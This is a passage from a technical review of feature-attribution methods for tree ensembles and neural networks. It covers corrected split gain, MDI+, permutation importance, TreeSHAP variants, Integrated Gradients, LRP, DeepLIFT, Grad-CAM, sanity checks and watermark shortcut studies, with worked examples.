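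Zhou and Hooker prove that the corrected score averages zero for any feature unrelated to the target in every rectangular region of the feature space. In their ten-feature test with deep trees, the correction raised the useful feature's average rank from tenth to between first and second. In the census data, the random column's score dropped to about zero. Conditional inference forests did nearly as well. In a single forest, however, useless features' scores still vary around zero, especially for features with many values, so a small positive score is weak evidence that a feature matters. Li and Wang's score also uses out-of-bag cases, but Zhou and Hooker say it reduces the bias without eliminating it.

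Agarwal and colleagues propose a larger change, called MDI+. It builds on a little-known fact, that a decision tree gives the same predictions as a linear regression on its own splits. Each split becomes a term that has one value for the cases it sends left, another for the cases it sends right, and zero for cases that never reach it. The ordinary version of this regression has no protection against overfitting and can describe a smooth trend only as a series of steps. MDI+ replaces it, tree by tree:

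1. For each feature that the tree uses, collect the terms for its splits and add the feature itself, so that a straight-line trend needs no steps.
2. Fit a regression on all these terms that penalizes large weights. The type of regression can suit the target, such as logistic regression for classes.
3. Predict each case with weights estimated without that case, using only one feature's terms and setting all the others to their averages.
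4. Score the feature by how well these predictions match the target, using R² or another measure.

The scores are then averaged over the trees. In simulations based on real data sets, MDI+ was often more than 10% better than its closest competitor at identifying the informative features. Forests refitted in this way also predicted better than ordinary ones, with a higher R² on test data in 17 of 18 regression tasks and an average improvement of 4.4%.

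But MDI+ describes the refitted forest, which is a different model from the original. This is not a problem for a biologist looking for genes behind a disease, and Agarwal and colleagues present MDI+ mainly as a way to learn about the population the data came from. An auditor reporting on a forest that a bank already uses, though, needs a score for that forest.

*Just add noise* offers a new correction for the bias in data that mix continuous and categorical features, and combines it with a selection procedure that controls the rate of false discoveries.

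### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ignores how the trees were built and tests the finished model:

1. Measure the model's error on a set of cases with known answers.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases, leaving everything else as it is.
3. Measure the error of the same model again, without retraining it.
4. Take the increase in error as the feature's importance. Repeating the shuffle and averaging makes the result more stable.

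As a formula, the importance of feature j is

PIⱼ = (1/n) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where L is a measure of error, such as squared error or a count of wrong classifications. In a random forest, Breiman's version shuffles the feature among each tree's out-of-bag cases and averages the results over the trees.

A linear model shows what this number measures. Suppose that the model multiplies a feature x by w, that the target really changes by β for each unit of x, and that x is independent of the other features. With squared error, x contributes (β − w)² × Var(x) to the model's error. After shuffling, the values of x have nothing to do with the target, and the contribution is (β² + w²) × Var(x). The difference, which is the permutation importance, is

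2wβ × Var(x)

Let w be 2 and the variance be 1. If β is also 2, the importance is 8. If β is 0, so that x is pure noise that the model fitted as signal, the importance is 0. If β is −1, the importance is −4, and the model would predict better with x shuffled. In all three cases the output rises by 2 for each unit of x, so permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, but not how strongly the feature affects the output.

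The difference matters to the people affected by the output. Suppose a lender's model raises the estimated risk of everyone in one district, although they default no more often than other borrowers. The district may have a permutation importance of about zero even though people are refused loans because of it. The choice of error measure can also hide an effect. If shuffling a feature moves a borrower's predicted probability of repayment from 0.95 to 0.75, the predicted class stays the same, so an importance score based on the number of correct classifications is unaffected.

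The formula also shows why held-out data are necessary. If we fit the linear model by least squares and then measure its errors on the training cases, β appears to equal w, because we fitted w to those cases. The pure noise feature then seems to have an importance of 8 instead of 0, which is the same problem that split gain has.

A feature with a low score on held-out data may still contain useful information. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may lose little accuracy when we shuffle a feature if other features carry the same information.

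### TreeSHAP without the exponential sum

The Shapley formula has a term for every set of features, but for trees we can get the exact values without going through the sets one by one. The output of an ensemble is a sum or average over its trees, and Shapley values are linear, so TreeSHAP handles each tree separately and combines the results. (In a boosted classifier the trees usually add up to log-odds, and then so do the attributions, which do not sum to a probability.)

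A single tree can also be written as a sum over all the paths from its root to its leaves. Each path contributes the value at its leaf if the input meets every condition on the path, and zero otherwise. In *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, Laberge and Pequignot (2022) use this sum to give the first detailed proof that the interventional variant of TreeSHAP works.

Suppose that we compare a person with one reference case. Along a given path, there are a features whose conditions only the person meets, and b features whose conditions only the reference case meets. (Features whose conditions both meet make no difference, and if there is any feature whose conditions neither meets, the path contributes nothing.) If we start with the reference case and switch its features to the person's values one at a time, we are on this path only when we have switched all of the a features and none of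 the b features. With the features in random order, one of the a features completes the path if it comes after the other a − 1 and before all b. It therefore gets the leaf's value times

(a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

Each of the b features breaks the path if it comes after all a features and before the other b − 1, so it gets the leaf's value times −a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. The algorithm adds these amounts over all the leaves without having to list the sets of features.

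Laberge and Pequignot use the example of a model that returns 1 if both of its features are positive and 0 otherwise. Both features are 1 for the person and −1 for the reference case. Only one leaf has a nonzero value, and its path has a = 2 and b = 0. Each feature therefore gets 1! × 0!/2! = ½, and these add up to the difference of 1 between the two outputs.

Newer methods replace the factorials with an integral. A path's value is a product with one factor for each feature, and Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, calculate Shapley values for any model made of such products. If the factor for feature j is pⱼ when j is present and qⱼ when it is absent, its Shapley value is

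φᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ∫₀¹ Π [ (1 − t) qⱼ + t pⱼ ] dt

where the product runs over all the other features. Inside the integral, each of these is present with probability t. Since the factors multiply, the average over all sets is simply the product of the separate averages. In the example above, p is 1 and q is 0 for both features, so the value is the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is ½ again. With d features, evaluating the product at about d/2 well-chosen values of t gives the exact answer. For a survival analysis with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation, and allowing an error of one in a million cut this to 0.36 seconds.

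### The interventional and path-dependent variants

Interventional TreeSHAP is based on the calculation with a reference case. Averaging the results over many reference cases gives marginal Shapley values. The computation for each explanation is roughly proportional to trees × leaves per tree × reference cases.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the older variant, needs no reference cases. To find the output for a set of features, it starts at the root of each tree and follows the person's branch wherever a node splits on a feature in the set. At other nodes, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training cases that went that way. The work is roughly proportional to trees × leaves × depth², or about 2.3 million steps for 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6. For the same trees, the interventional variant needs about 6.4 million steps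 with 100 reference cases and 640 million with 10,000.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for explaining 8,000 predictions of a 20-tree model, with the same 8,000 cases as reference data. The interventional variant took about five minutes, the path-dependent variant took less than a tenth of a second, and the paper's own algorithm, FastPD, took 1.3 seconds. FastPD first goes through the reference cases once and records which of them would reach each leaf if the tree ignored its splits on certain features. It then looks up these records for each prediction and gives the same marginal values as a direct calculation.

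*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates neither conditional nor marginal Shapley values, however large the data set. It was designed to estimate the conditional values, which account for correlations between features. Its results match the marginal values when the features are independent, but can depend on how the tree is arranged when the features are correlated.

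### Identical predictions, opposite signs

Liu and colleagues prove this with a small example. A model has two features, x₁ and x₂, and returns 10 if both are low or both are high, and −5 otherwise. In the data, 500 cases have both features low, 250 have only x₁ low, 250 have only x₂ low, and 1,500 have both high. The average output is 7. To explain the output of 10 for a person with both features low, we divide the 3 points above the average between the two features.

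Tree A splits on x₁ first and then on x₂, and tree B does the reverse. Both have the same four leaves and make the same prediction for every possible input. The outputs for each set of present features, and the Shapley values that follow from them, are:

| | Path-dependent, tree A | Path-dependent, tree B | Marginal, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features present | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| x₁ present | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
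| x₂ present | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Both present | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | **4.25** | **−1.25** | **1.5** |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | **−1.25** | **4.25** | **1.5** |

According to the path-dependent values, x₁ raised this person's output in tree A and lowered it in tree B. The difference comes from the middle rows. When only x₁ is present, the algorithm follows the person to the low side at the root of tree A and averages over x₂ among the 750 cases there. Two thirds of these have a low x₂, so the conditional average is ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 5 = 5. When only x₂ is present, the algorithm follows both branches at the root. Since 30% of all cases have a low x₁, the marginal average is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. Tree A therefore uses a conditional average for x₁ and a marginal average for x₂, and tree B does the opposite. Using either kind of average for both features would give each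 a value of 1.5. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the value for x₁ in tree A converges to 4.25.

Training produces only one tree, but a slightly different sample of the data can lead to a different tree and reverse how path-dependent values rank the features. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* shows this with a similar pair of trees, whose first splits reduce impurity by almost exactly the same amount, so training could have produced either one. In 27% of cases, the two trees' path-dependent values rank the two features in opposite orders. They are −0.49 and −0.25 in one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other, while the marginal values are about −0.40 and −0.35 in both.

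Path-dependent values reflect the order of a tree's splits, but people can't read that order from the values. Nobody could tell from a 4.25 that tree A checks x₁ first, though they could see it by looking at the tree. The effect of split order therefore doesn't make the values a useful description of how the model works.

The problem is common enough to matter with real data. Liu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 96 data sets and scored the effects of single features and feature combinations using both exact marginal averages and the path-dependent approximation. In 33 of the data sets, at least one of the leading effects differed by more than 30% between the two methods. When they kept the marginal method but used only 100 reference cases, differences this large appeared in nine data sets, and with 50 reference cases they appeared in 18. They suggest doubling the number of reference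 cases to check whether the results change.

The variant people get depends on their software. Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the gradient boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent variant. Users of the Python package SHAP can choose the variant with the `feature_perturbation` setting. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives the interventional variant as the default in 2023, and Laberge and Pequignot specify that the package uses it by default whenever the user supplies reference data. The interventional variant can't run without such data, so a user who supplies none gets path-dependent values. Two analysts could therefore publish different "SHAP values" for the same XGBoost model without changing a setting. It is safer to choose the variant explicitly and report it with the reference data.

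### From attributions to importance

TreeSHAP explains single predictions, so analysts usually score a feature over a whole data set by averaging the absolute values of its attributions across all cases. Unlike permutation importance, this score doesn't use the true outcomes. In the linear model with w = 2, if x is normally distributed with a variance of 1, its average absolute attribution is about 1.6 whether β is 2, 0 or −1, while its permutation importance is 8, 0 or −4, respectively. When a feature ranks high by SHAP but has a permutation importance near zero on held-out data, one explanation is that the model responds strongly to the feature even though it doesn't help the model predict.

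*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) discusses evidence that global SHAP scores, like split gain, can favour features with many values. An earlier correction compares each feature's SHAP values on the training data with those on new data and shrinks them where they disagree. The paper adds a pessimistic score that penalizes features whose apparent importance is unstable. This score lowers the importance of useless features with many values, though the paper doesn't claim that it removes the bias completely. The uncorrected scores can still describe the model correctly. If a forest that predicts income has fitted noise in the survey weight, its outputs do change with the survey weight, so a high SHAP score is correct for that forest but misleading as evidence about what predicts income.

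| Score | Question it answers | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Split gain | How much did the feature's splits improve the fit to the training data? | Favours features with many possible values, especially in deep trees; useless features score above zero |
| Split gain with out-of-bag correction | How much of that improvement holds for cases the tree did not train on? | Averages zero for useless features, but varies more for those with many values |
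| MDI+ | How well do the feature's terms alone predict the target in a refitted forest? | Describes the refitted forest, and depends on the chosen regression and measure of fit |
| Permutation importance on held-out data | How much does the model's accuracy depend on the feature? | Misses effects on the output that do not improve accuracy; low for features that others can replace |
| Average absolute TreeSHAP value, interventional | How far does the feature typically move the output away from the average for the reference cases? | Varies with the reference cases; high for noise that the model has fitted |
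| Average absolute TreeSHAP value, path-dependent | The same, approximately, using the case counts stored in the trees | Depends on the order of the splits when features are correlated; high for noise that the model has fitted |

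## How feature importance is computed for neural networks

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so explaining it by switching features on and off takes many runs of the network. A faster approach uses backpropagation, the algorithm normally used to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back through the layers to calculate how the output changes with each parameter. It can continue past the first layer to calculate how the output changes with each feature. Most attribution methods for neural networks are variations on this backward pass that differ in the quantity they pass back through the layers. For an image, the resulting scores form a heat map, or saliency map.

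### The gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. A backward pass computes gradients by working from the output back to the input, multiplying the signal by each weight it meets. At a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the signal passes through if the unit's input was positive and stops otherwise. One backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel in an image. These gradients are not measured relative to a baseline input, and they do not add up to the output.

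Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the main weakness of the gradient with a network that has one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x, the only feature, until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't change the output. Yet the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0.

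*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this problem saturation. It also affects methods that remove one feature at a time. If the output is the sum of two features but can't exceed 1, and both features are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1.

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model this gives weight times value, and in a ReLU network without constant terms (biases) the scores add up exactly to the output. But it still gives 0 in the example above, and a small change in input can make the score jump. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), the score for x rises from 0 at x = 9.9 to 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1 because the bias contributes −10.

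Two older methods change how signals pass backward through each ReLU. Deconvolution blocks every negative signal, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals and any signal that reaches an inactive unit. Both methods can miss features that count against a class. Guided backpropagation became popular largely because its pictures look cleaner.

### Integrated Gradients

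Sundararajan and colleagues avoid saturation by averaging the gradient over a whole path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a photograph with a black baseline, the path is a series of copies that brighten from black to the original. The software calculates the gradient at perhaps 20 to 300 points on the path, averages the results for each pixel, and multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

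In the one-feature network, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between f(2) and f(0). For any number of features, Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the difference in output between the two ends of the path, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check this sum and take more steps if it doesn't match the difference.

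Many other paths would give complete attributions. The straight line is the only single path that always treats two interchangeable features alike, but averaging over several paths can do so too. Shapley values with one baseline average the attributions over all the paths that switch features one at a time. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the straight line the first feature is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full output of 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

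The method needs access to the network's internals, but only to calculate gradients quickly. Two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions, so Integrated Gradients describes a network's behaviour. Its attributions can still prompt someone to examine the network's internals. In a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given protein, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell these atoms apart.

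### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline in the one-feature network changes the attribution, even though the input is still 2 and the output still 1:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With more than one feature, changing the baseline can also move credit from one feature to another. In the example where the model outputs the smaller of two features, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives the first feature the same value at both ends of the path. The first feature therefore gets 0 and the second gets 1, which reverses the earlier result even though the output is 0 at both baselines.

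Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and produces an output near zero, such as a black image, though they accept that an image of random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for any black pixel, so that pixel scores 0 even if the network relies on it. White pixels likewise score 0 with a white baseline. A black baseline is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a network uses a dark patch on a scan.

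According to Sarpong and Commey, other common baselines are the average input, examples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a network that reads DNA, they got sensible results by comparing a sequence with the usual frequencies of the four letters, or with shuffled copies of the same sequence. These two baselines measure slightly different things. Shuffling keeps the letters but destroys their order, so importance can be assigned only to the arrangement.

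### Propagating contributions instead of gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its inputs. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how each unit passes its "relevance" back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. For example, if a unit has a value of 4, made up of 6 from one input and −2 from another, and its relevance is also 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. Every layer passes back the total relevance it received, so the pixel scores add up to the output, apart from any relevance absorbed by biases.

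The division is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. One variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator. Another, LRP-αβ, handles positive and negative contributions separately. With the common settings α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs in the example would receive 8 and −4. These scores add up to 4, as the earlier ones do, so conservation alone does not determine the scores.

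DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from a baseline. It first runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each unit's value differs between them. For each step it then calculates a multiplier, which is the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the one-feature network, as x goes from 0 to 2:

1. 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, so the multiplier is −1.
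2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the multiplier is −1 ÷ −2 = ½.
3. f goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier for the last subtraction is −1.

The product is ½, and multiplying by the change in x gives 1, the same as Integrated Gradients. The scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output, and one backward pass is enough to compute them.

The saving has a cost. LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

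f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

which agree for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first but 2 and −1 in the second, because the second subtracts the 1 at an earlier step. The scores therefore depend on the network's working, though nobody could infer that working from a 2 in place of a 1.5.

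DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT with many baselines and averages the results, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output for those baselines. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes it as a fast estimate of marginal Shapley values, but warns that DeepLIFT's estimates are biased. In the smaller-of-two example, DeepLIFT's standard rule gives all the credit to the smaller feature, although each feature's Shapley value is ½. Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule that treats positive and negative changes separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

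These methods are described differently but can produce the same or similar attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and gradient × input coincide in ReLU networks with no biases and a baseline of zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves more generally that any attribution method that is complete and linear, and that gives 0 to features the model ignores, equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to a model cause only small changes in its attributions, the remainder is small for models that are close to linear.

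### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where in the image its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the maps from the last convolutional layer:

1. Calculate the gradient of the score for one class, such as "dog", with respect to every value in every map.
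2. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. At each position, add up the maps' values multiplied by these weights, and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Stretch the resulting grid over the image.

The Grad-CAM heatmap is coarse because the last convolutional grid may have only 14 by 14 cells, so it locates regions but does not score individual pixels. Its values do not add up to the output. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens the heatmap by multiplying it by the result of guided backpropagation, so it also misses the negative evidence that guided backpropagation misses.

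| Method | What it passes backward | What its scores add up to | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The output's rate of change | Nothing in particular | None |
| Gradient × input | The same, multiplied by the feature's value at the end | The output, in a ReLU network without biases | Zero, implicitly |
| Integrated Gradients | Rates of change at many points along a path | Output minus baseline output | One |
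| LRP | Shares of the output | The output, apart from what biases and stabilizing terms absorb | Usually zero, implicitly |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from the baseline | Output minus baseline output | One |
| DeepSHAP | The same, averaged over baselines | Output minus average baseline output | Many |
| Grad-CAM | The class score's rate of change, as far as the last convolutional layer | Nothing in particular | None |

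### Words

A language model converts each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Unlike the word itself, these numbers can change slightly, so the methods calculate a score for each number and then combine the scores into one per word, often by adding them up.

Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros as the baseline. No word has this embedding, so the baseline could never occur in a text. They justify the choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. They tested this baseline on a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions largely agreed with handwritten rules, such as "how many" indicating a number, but also showed that the network associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

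Many people have used attention weights instead. In a model with attention, each position in the text collects information from other positions as a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. These weights are part of the network's computation, so obtaining them takes no extra work. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a word can also affect the output by routes other than attention. Their objection concerned an older kind of network that also carries information forward in a memory, but it applies to transformers, the architecture of most current language models, because they also pass each position's information directly from layer to layer. After the first layer, a position also holds a mixture of several words, so attention to that position is not the same as attention to the word that stood there.

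Large attention weights can also have little to do with meaning. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) cites work in which language models gave strong attention to the first words of a text regardless of what those words were. Researchers have responded by combining the weights across layers (attention rollout) or by adapting LRP to attention. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compared its own saliency method with both of these and with raw attention, using a model that gives text answers about images. It deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. Its method did as well as the alternatives or better. Attention weights directly describe only how one layer mixes its inputs, so they have to pass tests of this kind before anyone can treat them as attributions.

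### Preferences for certain words and positions

Kamp and colleagues tested whether attribution methods favour some words or positions regardless of the task. They made texts of 20 items, such as periods and commas, in random order and gave the texts random labels. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on 8,000 texts at a time, with ten random starting points for each. Because the labels were random, the models did no better than chance on new texts. The researchers then used each of six methods to pick the single most important item in each test text: LIME, a version of SHAP, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input.

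If position had no effect on importance scores, each of the 20 positions would rank highest about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the results departed from this on a scale from 0 to 1. On the texts of periods and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. But Integrated Gradients tended to rank periods above commas in ModernBERT. Across the three kinds of text, ModernBERT's explanations usually depended less on position than BERT's did, and more on which item was being scored.

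In a second experiment, the models had a real task, detecting statements about causes. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six orders, so every sentence was first, second and last equally often. Both models performed almost perfectly. BERT's most important word was still in the last sentence slightly too often, mainly in the non-causal texts, where no word such as "because" stood out.

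Random labels ensure that position is unrelated to the right answer, but a trained model may still respond to position. BERT may have learned by accident to respond to the first item, in which case a high score for that item would be correct. Kamp and colleagues argue that some of the bias must come from the methods, because different methods disagree about the same model. They do disagree, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, so both could be right. Two standard checks measure how the prediction changes when only the top word remains or when it is deleted. Both gave results at or near zero for every method, so they could not settle the question. The safest conclusion is that a word may be highlighted because of the choice of method and model, and that changing the order of the sentences is an easy way to check.

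### Randomisation tests

In 2018 researchers mostly judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether the maps depended on the model. One replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorize. If a method explains what the original network has learned, its map should look very different in both tests from the map for that network.

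The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. A bird was still recognizable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which preserves the bird's outline whatever the network does. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when the signs were included, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

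Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had affected these results. A picture of a single handwritten digit has nothing else to highlight, so even a sound method might produce a map of the digit for both a random network and a trained one. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one task, each picture placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient.

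This corrects the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The maps that first persuaded people are still in doubt, because on an ordinary photograph of one object, a convincing map may look the same with random parameters. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that passing the test proves too little to help people choose between methods. The test is still used as a minimum requirement. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a method related to Grad-CAM, reports it because a method can do well on other measures while depending very little on the model.

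### The watermark study

In a well-known success for saliency maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP on a model that recognized horses. The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier, and not a neural network. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures, and the researchers concluded that the model was using it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a map would highlight a watermark even if the model did not use it.

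They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it didn't help distinguish cats from dogs. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, which is 0.5 for guessing.

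| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks, which performed equally well in every test, had not learned it. A method that can detect shortcuts should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

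Clark and colleagues tested Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline, so with one baseline it approximates Integrated Gradients. They gave each network the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and divided the average absolute importance score in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained (R², in per cent).

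| Method | Watermark present or absent (all networks) | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or no-watermark training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 17 |

The watermark's score was almost the same whether it had been a useful clue or meaningless decoration during training. Scores differed more for networks trained without watermarks, but these networks gave the watermark the highest scores, which is the opposite of what a method for detecting shortcuts should produce. An edge detector also gave the watermarked area a raised score. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture.

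They then reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks performed as well as before, but the watermark now lowered the score of its area under LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, and under Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. It still raised the score under Deconvolution and LRP-αβ. A second study varied the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained with lightness as a clue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer a clue. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, however the networks had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, reacted to lightness only in networks trained with it as a clue.

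### The model's part and the picture's part

Much of this follows from the baseline, which Clark and colleagues left at the methods' default of zero. In the ordinary colour code zero is black, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline, and a method that multiplies by that distance will tend to score it highly. Reversing the code turns the baseline white and brings the watermark close to it. The scores therefore reflect how the picture differs from a black or a white one, which is not what someone looking for shortcuts wants to know. A copy of the same picture without the watermark would be a better baseline, but only people who already suspect the watermark can use one.

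Taking absolute values also removes the direction of a feature's effect. In a confounded network the watermark should push the output towards "dog", while in a balanced one it should have no consistent direction. Adebayo and colleagues had found that randomising a network scrambled the signs of Integrated Gradients' scores but left their sizes similar, so signed scores might have separated the two groups better. Clark and colleagues removed the signs because they wanted a general measure of importance. Heat maps often show absolute values too, and the result applies directly to those that do.

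High scores in the networks trained without watermarks are not necessarily false either. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark disturbed their outputs. An attribution that reflects this disturbance is correct, but it is not evidence that the network learned to associate watermarks with dogs. Distinguishing accurate scores from false ones would require comparing each score with the change in output when the watermark is removed, which the study's ratio does not do. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark to cancel out its effect, as models do with suppressors.

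The study covers one small architecture, and its five methods are not independent, because Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε are all closely related to gradient × input. It leaves out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the two methods that passed the 2018 tests. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem gives some reason to expect similar problems with other complete methods, and they suggest that the resemblance to an edge detector may carry over. Even with these limits, the result weakens the support that the horse pictures seemed to give. The horse model was of a different kind, but if LRP behaved there as it did in these networks, the map would have highlighted the watermark whether or not the model relied on it. In that case, the shortcut was exposed by the further discovery that the watermark was associated with one class.

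No one appears to have replied directly to Clark and colleagues yet, but two later experiments bear on their conclusion. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trained a network on pictures in which a white square in the corner marked automobiles. The network's accuracy was 98% with the square and 63% without it. On pictures with the square, a gradient map pointed to the corner 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%, but the square's visual salience could explain this. On pictures without the square, they still pointed to the corner 56% and 92% of the time. The corner had nothing salient in it then, so Grad-CAM was probably reflecting something the network had learned, unless it tends to point there for any network.

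Using such maps to correct a network is harder. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) planted watermarks in pictures of digits, used several explanation methods to locate and remove them, and retrained the networks on the edited pictures. Networks retrained using Shapley explanations still relied heavily on the watermark, and LRP reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. With the paper's own method, which describes pictures using a dictionary of concepts built independently of the model, the retrained networks came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of networks trained on clean pictures.

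## The shape of an effect and the interactions between features

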